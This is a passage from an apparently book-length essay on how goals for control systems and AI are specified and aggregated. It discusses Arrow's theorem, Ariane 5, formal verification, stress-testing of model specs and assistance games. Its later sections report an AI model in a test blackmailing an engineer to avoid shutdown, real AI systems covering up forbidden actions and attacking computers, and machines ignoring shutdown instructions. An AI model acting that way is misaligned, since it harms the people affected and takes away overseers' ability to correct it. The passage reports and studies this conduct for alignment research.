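The heating plans show why this isn't enough. Suppose one engineer ranks them by cost, noise and hours of heat. Each criterion is as simple as Scott and Antonsson require, but if the engineer prefers whichever plan is better on two of the three, the preferences form the same cycle as before. Gaertner (2018) makes this objection in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem stretching to other fields*, using four designs of increasing power ranked by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. The Dutch philosopher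 Maarten Franssen had argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem applies fully to such problems, though he saw one difference, that voters normally count equally and criteria normally do not.

Franssen is right if the engineer has only rankings, but engineers often have more. Suppose the engineer values each decibel of quiet at £2 a month and each hour of heat at £4. Adding the cost of the noise to the bill and subtracting the value of the heat gives a net cost of £94 for Basic, £90 for Quiet and £98 for Long, so Quiet is best and no cycle is possible. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, therefore asked both sides to distinguish between combining preferences and combining measured performance. But the £2 and the £4 do not come from the measurements, and the night workers would not accept the same figures as the tenants who are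 short of money.

McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017), in *Impossible by design?*, therefore think that whether the theorem applies depends on the stage of the project. Early on, it applies because members of a design team disagree about what the criteria are and how much they matter. Once they agree on the criteria and how to measure them, it no longer does. This is sensible for a team whose members want the same product to succeed, but the nurse and the couple can agree on how to measure temperature and noise and still want different heating.

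Others have asked how much the theorem matters in practice. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) showed that the pairwise comparison charts many designers use give the same results as the Borda count. They thought losing independence was devastating in theory, but not clearly so in practice. The simulations in *Do design decisions depend on "dictators"?* support this view. Even a little shared structure in how people see the options made cycles much rarer, and with somewhat more structure, cycles arose in at most 5% of cases.

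*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same argument to AI testing, treating each metric in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the AI models. Some common ways of combining metrics can reverse the order of two models when a third is added. The proposed solution is again to give up unrestricted domain, using a condition that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1966, under which majority comparisons always produce a ranking.

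### How much each person cares

Rankings do not show how strongly anyone feels. Suppose each group of tenants now scores the plans from 0 to 10, where 0 means no better than having no heating.

| Plan | Short of money | Night workers | Retired | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 10 | 2 | 9 | 21 | 180 | 2 |
| Quiet | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 216 | 3 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 160 | 4 |

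Each group ranks the plans as it did before, and there is no longer a cycle, but the winner now depends on how the groups' scores are combined. Basic has the highest sum, Quiet has the highest product, and Long gives its worst-off group a higher score than the other plans give theirs.

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains to control engineers how the choice between such rules depends on which comparisons between people make sense. Adding the scores assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. If the night workers had doubled all their scores, the sums would have been 23, 28 and 22, and Quiet would have won. Doubling their scores also doubles every product, which leaves the order unchanged, so the product suits cases where nobody can compare one person's scale with another's. Under the *maximin* rule, which economists associate with the philosopher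 John Rawls, the designer chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. This requires knowing who is worst off, but not by how much.

Arrow left strengths of preference out of his theorem because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen proved in 1970 that including them does not help avoid Arrow's result unless they can be compared between people. The product of people's scores seems not to need such a comparison, but it avoids the theorem by relaxing Arrow's independence condition. Each score depends on a fixed benchmark, in this case a block without heating, which somebody has to choose.

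If money is the common unit, a tenant with a large pension can offer £50 for a warm noon more easily than a neighbour who is behind with the rent. People can also exaggerate their scores. If the retired tenants gave Quiet 0 instead of 3, its product would fall to zero and Basic, which they much prefer, would win. Hall and colleagues suggest using measurements that people cannot misreport, such as the electricity a household exports to the grid. They also set out when a measurement gives the same social ranking as people's true costs, which the designer usually cannot observe.

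Tenants could instead grade each plan in words, such as "good" or "poor", and choose the plan with the best median grade. With an odd number of tenants, this method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. But "good" has to mean much the same to everyone. If tenants have very different standards, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

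### Fairness over time

A controller makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so people can take turns bearing a burden. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two people have to do an unpleasant task twice. Each time, one of them can do it alone at a burden of 10, or they can share it at a burden of 8 each. A controller that minimises the larger burden on each occasion makes them share, and each bears a total of 16. One that minimises the larger total over both occasions has them take turns, and each bears 10. The objective therefore has to specify both how to compare people and over what period.

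However, promises of later compensation can fail. Hall and colleagues simulated households with batteries on a shared electricity grid, using a controller that planned several hours ahead, carried out the first step and then planned again. When they cut the capacity of the lines to three households, the maximin plan spread the burden across everyone. But after repeated replanning, the household with the largest burden was worse off than under a rule that minimised total cost, and the total cost was 13% higher. With the product rule, the total cost was 4% higher. Hall and colleagues point out that a plan can give a household no energy at first and make up for it later, but the compensation may never arrive if the controller carries out only the first step of each plan.

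### When one person cannot rank the options

So far every tenant has been able to rank the plans. Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when someone cannot rank the options even with all the facts. For a retired tenant, Quiet and Long may be *on a par*. Neither is better, and taking £5 a month off the price of Long does not make it the better plan. Dobbe and colleagues quote Chang's description of such options as "in the same neighborhood of value" but very different in kind.

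One might say instead that the plans cannot be compared. Chang answers this in a 2002 paper, *The Possibility of Parity*, with the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly better Michelangelo would not clearly beat Mozart. But anyone can say that Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang argues that such a small improvement cannot turn two artists who are comparable into two who are not, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics can reply that the same kind of reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed. Chang considers this reply and rejects it, but the argument still depends on the claim that no single step makes the difference.

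Parity is a different problem from a voting cycle. A cycle needs at least three voters and can arise even when each of them finds the choice easy, while parity can trouble a tenant who lives alone. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover parity, because Arrow assumed that each person can rank all the options, allowing ties. Treating Quiet and Long as tied would misrepresent the retired tenant's view. If they were tied, and Long with the discount were better than Long, then Long with the discount would also have to be better than Quiet, and the tenant doesn't think it is.

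The remedies differ as well. Scores on a common scale would break the tenants' cycle, but the retired tenant has no accurate score to give. Chang thinks that people in this position can give themselves a new reason for one option by committing to it. If so, the tenant's rate of exchange between quiet and warmth does not exist until the tenant commits, and a system cannot learn it beforehand.

### Asking the public what an AI system should do

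Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, distinguished a pilot supervising an autopilot, where everyone on board wants to land safely, from a system that affects a whole society. In the second case, people also have to settle which values to trade off, who benefits and who bears the burdens. Rahwan and co-authors had built a public website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do in ethical dilemmas, and had collected more than 30 million decisions. The visitors were self-selected, and their answers did not set the objective of any car.

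In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model on it. They then compared this model with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

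This shows that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that one objective can stand for people who disagree. The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, and the organisers left out statements that divided them, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. The constitution represented what the groups had in common, but the model still had to respond when a user raised a disputed question.

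Researchers at Google DeepMind used a voting rule more directly in a 2024 study in *Science*. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting method that can handle cycles picked the winner. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But a group may find it easier to agree on a statement than on a policy, because a statement can be vague about who would bear the burden.

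In August 2025 OpenAI published a study in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked alternative answers from its models. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave. It found that people largely agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they did not. Broad agreement of this kind can hide considerable disagreement. A controller set to 21 °C would exactly match the fifteen tenants' average preference, but ten of them would still want a different temperature.

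## How complete specifications turn out to be in practice

The fifteen tenants could vote on the noon temperature because somebody knew they lived in the block and each could name a preferred temperature. Many projects start with a less complete list of people and a vaguer idea of what those people want. To find out how much specifications leave out, researchers have studied finished projects, surveyed companies and traced faults back to their causes.

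### One access card for 30,000 people

University College London used to have separate access control systems for places such as its library and fitness centre. A project called RALIC combined them into one, which went into service in 2007 with about 30,000 users. According to *SAFFRON* (2018), a study that reused RALIC's data, more than 60 groups had a stake in the project, and their requirements sometimes conflicted.

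Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010), in *StakeNet*, used the RALIC project to test a simple way of finding stakeholders. They asked known stakeholders to recommend others, then asked those people the same, and so on. They surveyed and interviewed 68 stakeholders. The method found most of the people and roles that mattered, including a critical role that the project had overlooked, which had significantly affected its success.

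In *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), the researchers began with a stakeholder list of 22 names and 28 roles, which grew to 127 names and 70 roles after four rounds and 61 responses. Not everyone on the longer list was important, since the researchers' own reconstruction of the project identified 85 stakeholders.

In *StakeRare*, Lim and Finkelstein (2012) collected requirements from 87 stakeholders. Each person rated a starting list, and software suggested further requirements that people with similar ratings had cared about, much as an online shop recommends books. The resulting list was more complete than the one from the project's own method and took much less time to produce.

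This supports the engineers' reply that many omissions come from too little effort. But the evidence comes from one project at one university, and the research began two years after the system went live, when people already knew who mattered. The researchers also judged their method against a list they had built from project documents and interviews. Anyone whom nobody had recorded or mentioned would be missing from both that list and the method's results.

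### Requirements that surface late

Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started a broader survey, known as NaPiRE, in 2012 because research on requirements had so little general evidence behind it. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) describes how researchers in several countries have since repeated it. In Brazil, 74 organisations each named up to five problems that they considered critical. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that 31 of them (42%) named incomplete or hidden requirements, and 12 ranked this as their worst problem. The same number complained that requirements were too abstract, but only three ranked that worst.

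These figures show which problems companies consider serious, not how much of a typical specification is missing. Companies also can't report a missing requirement that they never discovered. More than half of the Brazilian organisations did not rank incompleteness among their five worst problems.

Records of actual faults are better evidence. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, examined errors that testers found while assembling and testing the software of the planetary spacecraft Voyager and Galileo. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had serious or catastrophic effects. For each error, Lutz identified the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in working methods that had made the mistake likely.

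In about half of these dangerous errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the program had the right function but carried it out wrongly. The main cause was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the errors with that cause, a requirement was missing altogether. Where two parts of the system failed to fit together, the cause was overwhelmingly poor communication between teams, not within them. Less dangerous errors more often came from the design stage, so gaps in the requirements were a particular problem for safety.

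The engineers also deserve some credit, because their tests caught all of these errors before the spacecraft flew. Lutz counted errors, not requirements, so the figures don't show what proportion of the requirements the engineers got right.

Omissions are also the errors most likely to survive testing. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) analyzed problem reports from large projects and found that most of the errors discovered late, for example once the software was in use, were cases of missing logic, where the code was simpler than the problem required. A tester who works from a list of requirements has no reason to test for something that isn't on it.

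Some requirements are missing because nobody could have known about them. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski argue that engineers on complicated projects such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they studied seven spacecraft whose software requirements had changed after launch because something unexpected had happened. Most of the changes were new requirements to deal with rare events or to compensate for hardware that had failed or proved limited. To the researchers' surprise, the original requirements had rarely been wrong. The critics' claim that needs change in use therefore holds even for an uncrewed spacecraft whose builders agree about its purpose.

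### A rocket that followed its specification

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited, destroying the four scientific satellites it carried. The inquiry board, led by the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, published an unusually clear account of the cause.

Ariane 5 carried two identical units to measure its position and movement, one active and one in reserve. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed to a format that could not hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came close to that limit. Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

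The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting it, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The reserve unit did this first, and the active unit, which had the same software and data, followed within a tenth of a second. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as a reading of the rocket's movement. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow and began to break apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

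The board found that the supplier of the units "was only following the specification given to it". Shutting down made sense on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults, because two units are unlikely to suffer the same fault at once. But a software mistake affects both units in the same way. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the machine satisfied the specification, S, but the domain knowledge, K, was false.

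The engineers had not been careless in an obvious sense. They had considered protecting seven numbers against this kind of failure and deliberately left three unprotected to limit the processor's workload. Their reasoning was sound for Ariane 4. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but they had left it running early in the flight so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature.

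The requirements for the units did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so nobody tested the units against it. The board concluded that a ground test with a simulated flight path would have exposed the problem. The specification had been complete enough for the earlier rocket, but engineers reused it unchanged for Ariane 5, where it was incomplete.

### Where formal specifications have worked

For some systems, engineers write a *formal specification* in a mathematical language so that a computer can check a proof that the program satisfies it. One of the best known of these systems is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what each program may do with the computer's memory and processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code did only what the specification allowed. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about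 20 person-years.

Writing the proof also improved the specification. At one stage the team made about 500 changes to two versions of it, roughly half of them to fix errors in the design. The finished system has since stood up well to attack. In an American military research programme, professional hackers began with control of a less important part of a helicopter's computer and could not reach the flight controls from there.

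A second success is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Its engineers wrote the safety-critical software by a method that required a proof at each step from the specification to the code, and they had nearly 28,000 statements to prove. Patrick Behm and colleagues reported in 1999 that neither later testing nor the trains' first months of service had revealed an error in the proved software.

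These results show that specifications are not always badly incomplete. Both systems' specifications refer mostly to things that the machine controls or can measure exactly, such as a block of memory or the position of a train. In both cases, a single organisation could decide what the specification should contain, and nobody disputes the goal, such as keeping two trains out of the same stretch of tunnel.

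On Line 14 the designers also shaped the physical surroundings to suit the specification, which a car manufacturer can't do with a city street. Glass walls with sliding doors separate the platforms from the track, so the software doesn't have to recognise a passenger who has fallen in front of a train.

Even in these domains, a proof covers only what the specification describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that steal data by exploiting the way processors work ahead of the program and measuring small differences in timing. The proofs for seL4 assumed that the hardware worked correctly and did not rule out such leaks. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested three formally verified systems for sharing data between computers and found 16 bugs, none in the proved protocols. Most were at the points where proved code met unproved code, and some were in the specifications.

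In the block of flats, the valve that cuts off the gas when the flame goes out would be a good candidate for a formal proof. A proof about the tenants' comfort could be just as rigorous, but someone would first have to replace comfort with something a sensor can measure, as the landlord did with the thermometer in the hall.

### 300,000 awkward requests

A chatbot's developers face nearly the opposite situation from the metro's, because a user can type anything. AI companies still use written specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such documents contradict themselves or give too little guidance.

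The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in the conversations of Anthropic's model Claude. AI models then wrote user requests in which the two values in a pair conflicted. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Obeying the user conflicts with giving the company sound advice. The researchers also produced versions in which the user leaned heavily toward one of the values. They ended up with more than 410,000 requests and selected 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

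Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. An AI grader scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 for strongly opposing it to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value, and used the larger of the two figures. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the result if six models score 3 and six score 6. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on more than 70,000.

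Disagreement between different companies' models proves little about any one document, since the companies may want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which all five were supposed to follow. Three AI judges from different companies read the document and voted on whether each answer complied.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
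| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give quite different answers and the judges fault every one, the specification may not allow any acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found several kinds of gap. In some examples, two principles conflicted. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with harm, so when information is both useful for research and dangerous, a model breaks one principle by answering and the other by refusing. In other examples, the wording was open to interpretation. Two models took opposite sides on whether a firm should charge less in poorer regions, and both answers were defensible. The Model Spec calls for "an objective point of view" but doesn't explain what that would be in this case.

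A third gap appeared where the Model Spec allowed different answers to the same request. A user in a dangerous place asked how to build tools for self-defence. All of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges rated both kinds of answer as equally acceptable under the spec.

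The judges themselves often disagreed about what the document required. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 72% of the time on average. That sounds respectable until one allows for luck. The judges flagged about 40% of answers as problematic, so two judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree in

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52,

or 52% of cases. The real judges therefore achieved (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, of the possible improvement on chance. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the model's answer because everything in it was true. Another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Two building inspectors who disagreed this often about "18 °C or above" would need new thermometers.

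These rates do not describe ordinary use, since even the random sample came from requests that the researchers had designed to be difficult, and newer models have since replaced all twelve. A failure by all five models may also come from a flaw in their shared training rather than from the document. But the examples are still convincing when read, and they are hard to blame on carelessness. The document had to cover far more situations than the engineers of Line 14 did, and it had to rely on words such as "objective" where they could use the position of a train.

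### Faster programmers, same instructions

In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue that the better AI systems become at producing software, the more its quality depends on specifications that people write. An experienced programmer who notices two contradictory requirements can ask the customer about them, whereas an AI system may pick one interpretation and produce a plausible program from it.

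They also point out that one misreading can spread to everything the system generates. Suppose the landlord asks for software that runs the heating "on cold nights". The AI system takes "cold" to mean below freezing, writes a program accordingly and adds tests at −1 °C and 1 °C. The program passes both tests because they are based on the same misreading. The tenants discover the error in November, when the heating stays off on a 5 °C night that they consider cold.

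Part of the argument is arithmetic, since removing coding faults raises the share that come from the specification, even as the software improves. Suppose a program has 100 faults, 40 from its specification and 60 from the coding. If AI removes nine-tenths of the coding faults, 46 faults remain, and the specification accounts for 87% of them instead of 40%. Sirqueira and Faciroli also make the stronger claim that AI systems are worse than people at noticing a bad specification. This may be true of some systems, but it doesn't have to be, since a developer can build one that asks questions before it starts.

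Their main quantitative evidence comes from a 2024 study by Shabnam Hassani and colleagues on checking texts for compliance with regulations. Models did much better when given a whole paragraph than when given one sentence at a time. Accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 30% to 63% for GPT-3.5, and from 33% to 69% for Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral.

This is good evidence that context helps a model interpret a text. It is little evidence for the paradox, because the models were classifying legal text, not writing software. The results also don't show that more capable models depend more on context. GPT-4 gained the most percentage points, but all three models roughly doubled their accuracy. Sirqueira and Faciroli present no new data. They cite a review of 39 studies on programmers' productivity, which found that 59% of the studies were exploratory.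 Their argument is a reasonable prediction, but their evidence doesn't include the experiment that would test it, in which stronger and weaker models work from the same flawed specifications.

### Teaching the reasons

A caretaker who knows that the 18 °C rule is meant to protect old people's health will also heat the bedroom of a tenant who is ill in bed, although the rule mentions only living rooms. If AI systems could likewise apply the reasons for a rule to cases it doesn't list, gaps in a specification would matter less. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its earlier constitution for Claude focused more on explicit principles than on judgment in particular situations, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The version published in January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), instead describes in detail the values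 and character the company hopes Claude will have.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether reasons carry over. They used fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. The researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

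| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

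The most striking result is in the last row, where the model was trained on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the training looked quite unlike the tests. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best result on a broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on close copies of the tests had little effect outside them.

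The quality of the explanations was crucial. When preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The experiment therefore still relied on a written specification, and it showed that a model can get more out of one that includes explanations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they don't expect the method to stop a model from exploiting loopholes if its other training rewards that.

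Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report similar success with ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. AI agents devised training methods that also worked on a test they had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already identified these failures and could measure them.

Experience with newer models is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey also works at Anthropic, on the team that studies what happens inside its models. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked other people's computers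 or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues measured a few cases in which lessons carried over, while Lindsey gives a general judgment without a rate. Together they suggest that teaching reasons can fill gaps in a specification, but that a developer can't rely on it to fill any particular gap. Checking is also becoming harder because, Lindsey explains, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

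The success that Kutasov and colleagues report also depends on people agreeing about the right answer. Nobody at Anthropic doubted that blackmail was wrong, so the researchers could count how often the model got it right. For the home-school curriculum, judges using the same document reached opposite verdicts, and a model that had learned every reason in it could still defend either one. The caretaker is in the same position once the sick tenant's bedroom is warm and the landlord asks who will pay for the gas.

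## Who may change the goal once the system is running

Before the sick tenant's bedroom can be heated, someone must have the power to change the rule that covers only living rooms, no matter who pays. In Wiener's theory, that power stayed outside the machine, with the person who sets the dial. Later engineers and theorists tried to include the choice of goal in the feedback loop, so that people could correct a running system's purpose as well as its performance. They gave the power to change the goal to different people, and sometimes to the machine.

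### An autopilot wired backwards

An autopilot keeps an aircraft level by moving the ailerons against any roll. If a mechanic connects it backwards, it increases the roll and never corrects the error. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) described a machine that could recover from such a mistake.

Ross Ashby had built this machine, which he called the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position determined the current that the unit sent to the other three. The currents moved the other magnets, which changed the currents again. With some settings of the connections, the magnets returned to the centre after a push, and with others they swung further and further out. When a magnet reached about 45 degrees, a switch stepped to another setting, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations. The switches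 kept stepping until the magnets stayed within their limits.

When Ashby reversed one of the homeostat's connections, its magnets became unstable, the switches stepped through a few settings, and the machine settled again. It also adapted to changes he had not thought of when he built it. He once joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they moved together, and the machine reached a stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable, because that setting depended on the fibre being in place.

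Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces Ashby's 1960 definition of an ultrastable system, which has two feedbacks. The ordinary one runs all the time. The second is much slower and changes how the controller reacts, but only when certain variables leave their limits. In an animal, these are the *essential variables*, which it must keep within limits to survive.

A second loop of this kind could fix the heating in the block of flats when hour-old readings make the temperature swing wider and wider. Whenever the flats went below 12 °C or above 28 °C, a switch would pick another gain at random from a list of mostly low ones. Eventually it should pick one that keeps the temperature within those limits, even if nobody has noticed that the readings are old.

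But the second loop corrects only the controller. If the top floor settles at 16 °C, the switch never moves, because 16 lies between 12 and 28. Survival sets the limits for a cat or a fish, but somebody has to choose them for a heating system, and that choice determines how cold the retired couple must get before anything changes. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) assumed throughout that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal".

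Ashby also showed that if a regulator can produce any outcome on demand, whatever the disturbance, then whoever sets its target has complete control of the outcome. A better thermostat therefore gives more control over the temperature to whoever can change its setting.

### Enough responses to go round

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* limits what any regulator can do. He explained it as a game in which one player chooses a row of a table, and the other sees the choice and picks a column. In the block, the weather determines the row and the caretaker picks the column.

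| Weather | Boiler low | Boiler medium | Boiler high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | right | warm | hot |
| Cold | cool | right | warm |
| Freezing | very cold | cool | right |

With all three settings, the caretaker can always make the flats "right". If the high setting breaks, freezing weather leaves them cool at best.

The general rule applies when no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that a caretaker who never touches the boiler gets a different result for every kind of weather. If there are r rows and c columns, then even the best choices leave at least r/c different outcomes. With nine kinds of weather and three settings, the flats will end up at three or more different temperatures. If variety is measured by logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

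variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

The law comes from counting the cells in a table, so no invention can get round it.

Ashby applied the law of requisite variety to Hitler, who was commonly said to have total control over Germany. By this law, Ashby wrote, Hitler's power of regulation "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", though he left it to the future to test whether this was true. The claim concerns how many different problems one person can respond to, not how much harm that person can do. A dictator can recruit officials to respond on his behalf, but they bring goals of their own.

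The law gives the landlord a practical reason to share control. One dial changes the temperature of all twenty flats together, so it cannot warm the couple's flat while cooling the nurse's. A valve on each radiator makes this possible by letting the tenants set their own targets. This argument depends only on what the controls can do, so it would hold even if the landlord cared nothing for fairness.

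### An alarm that the caretaker muted

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a method of safety analysis on the idea that one control loop can set limits for another. In her accident model, STAMP, a system is safe when it stays within stated limits, called *safety constraints*. An accident means that somebody or something failed to enforce a constraint, which can happen even if no part has broken.

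The method that goes with the model, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Second, they draw the control structure, with orders going down and information coming back up. Third, they look for control actions that would be unsafe. Fourth, they work out what could cause each one.

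In the block, one loss is the death of a tenant. The hazard is a boiler that keeps burning while there is too much carbon monoxide in a flat. The control structure runs from the safety regulator to the landlord, the caretaker, the electronic controller and the boiler. The relevant control action is closing the gas valve.

Leveson's method considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Here the first is the most serious: *the controller does not close the gas valve while carbon monoxide in a flat is above the limit.*

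A dead sensor or a jammed valve could cause this, and so could a deliberate change to the settings. Suppose false alarms have cut off the heating three times this winter. After complaints, the caretaker programs the controller to ignore any alarm shorter than half an hour. Every component now works as somebody set it. The landlord receives monthly figures for gas use and complaints, which both look better than before, but hears nothing about the new setting. Replacing the sensor would not help. The landlord has to forbid such changes, fix the cause of the false alarms and get a report of every alarm, and the regulator has to check that the landlord does so.

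The caretaker had changed a safety limit without the authority to do so. Leveson's method is good at exposing this, because each level in the hierarchy may set constraints only for the levels below and must respect those from above. The tenants' deaths are on the list of losses, but the tenants are not in the control structure unless somebody adds them, for example by giving them a direct line to the regulator. The analysis also starts from an agreed list of losses, so a team that leaves damp off the list will not look for control actions that cause it.

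Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt the method to AI. They provide prompts about how features of AI could make each part of the control loop fail, including the controller's decision rule, its model of what it controls, the sensors, the actuators and any delays. An AI system can be the controller, the thing under control, or both. They point out that every AI system in a structure may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a hazard.

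Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They consider only a simple system already in operation, and leave more complex ones, such as those with several AI agents or no single controller, for later work. They also set aside alignment and whether anyone should deploy a more capable system. Their method can therefore help the agency keep its monitoring within limits. It does not address the separate problem of people whose messages the agency reads and who might want to change what it monitors or stop the monitoring altogether.

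### A thermostat that asks first

Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should stay uncertain about what people want has a mathematical form called an *assistance game*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues set it out in 2016. In the game, a person and a machine share a score determined by the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine starts with probabilities for what those preferences might be, and revises the probabilities as the person acts, answers questions or reaches for the off switch.

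Suppose that a thermostat could warm one tenant's flat at noon. It assigns a 60% chance that this would be worth 6 points to the tenant and a 40% chance that it would cost the tenant 4. Doing nothing scores zero. Going ahead scores, on average,

0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2.

If the thermostat asks first and acts only if the tenant agrees, its average score is 0.6 × 6, or 3.6. Letting the tenant overrule it improves its score, without a separate rule requiring it to obey. In a 2017 paper, the same four researchers applied this reasoning to an off switch and found that the machine's incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it is and how reliably the person decides.

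The tenant's power is therefore conditional. Suppose that the tenant gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking then scores

3.6(1 − e) − 1.6e = 3.6 − 5.2e,

which is better than going ahead only if e is below about 31%. Now suppose that after a winter of observation the thermostat is 95% sure that the tenant wants the heat. Going ahead scores 5.5 and asking scores 5.7 − 5.9e, so asking is worthwhile only if the tenant errs less than about 3.4% of the time. A tenant who presses the wrong button once in twenty times will find that the thermostat no longer asks.

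This does little harm if the thermostat's certainty is justified. But a designer chose the list of possible preferences, and if the tenant's real preference is not on it, the thermostat can become confident in a wrong one. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors of this kind can lead a machine in such a game to ignore an instruction to shut down. Whoever wrote the machine's starting beliefs therefore holds part of the power to revise the goal.

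The critics' objection that nobody can learn an unsettled standard applies here too. Say that warming the whole block at noon is worth 6 points to the retired couple and costs the nurse 4, and that the thermostat knows both figures exactly. If the couple's points have weight a and the nurse's have weight 1 − a, warming the block scores

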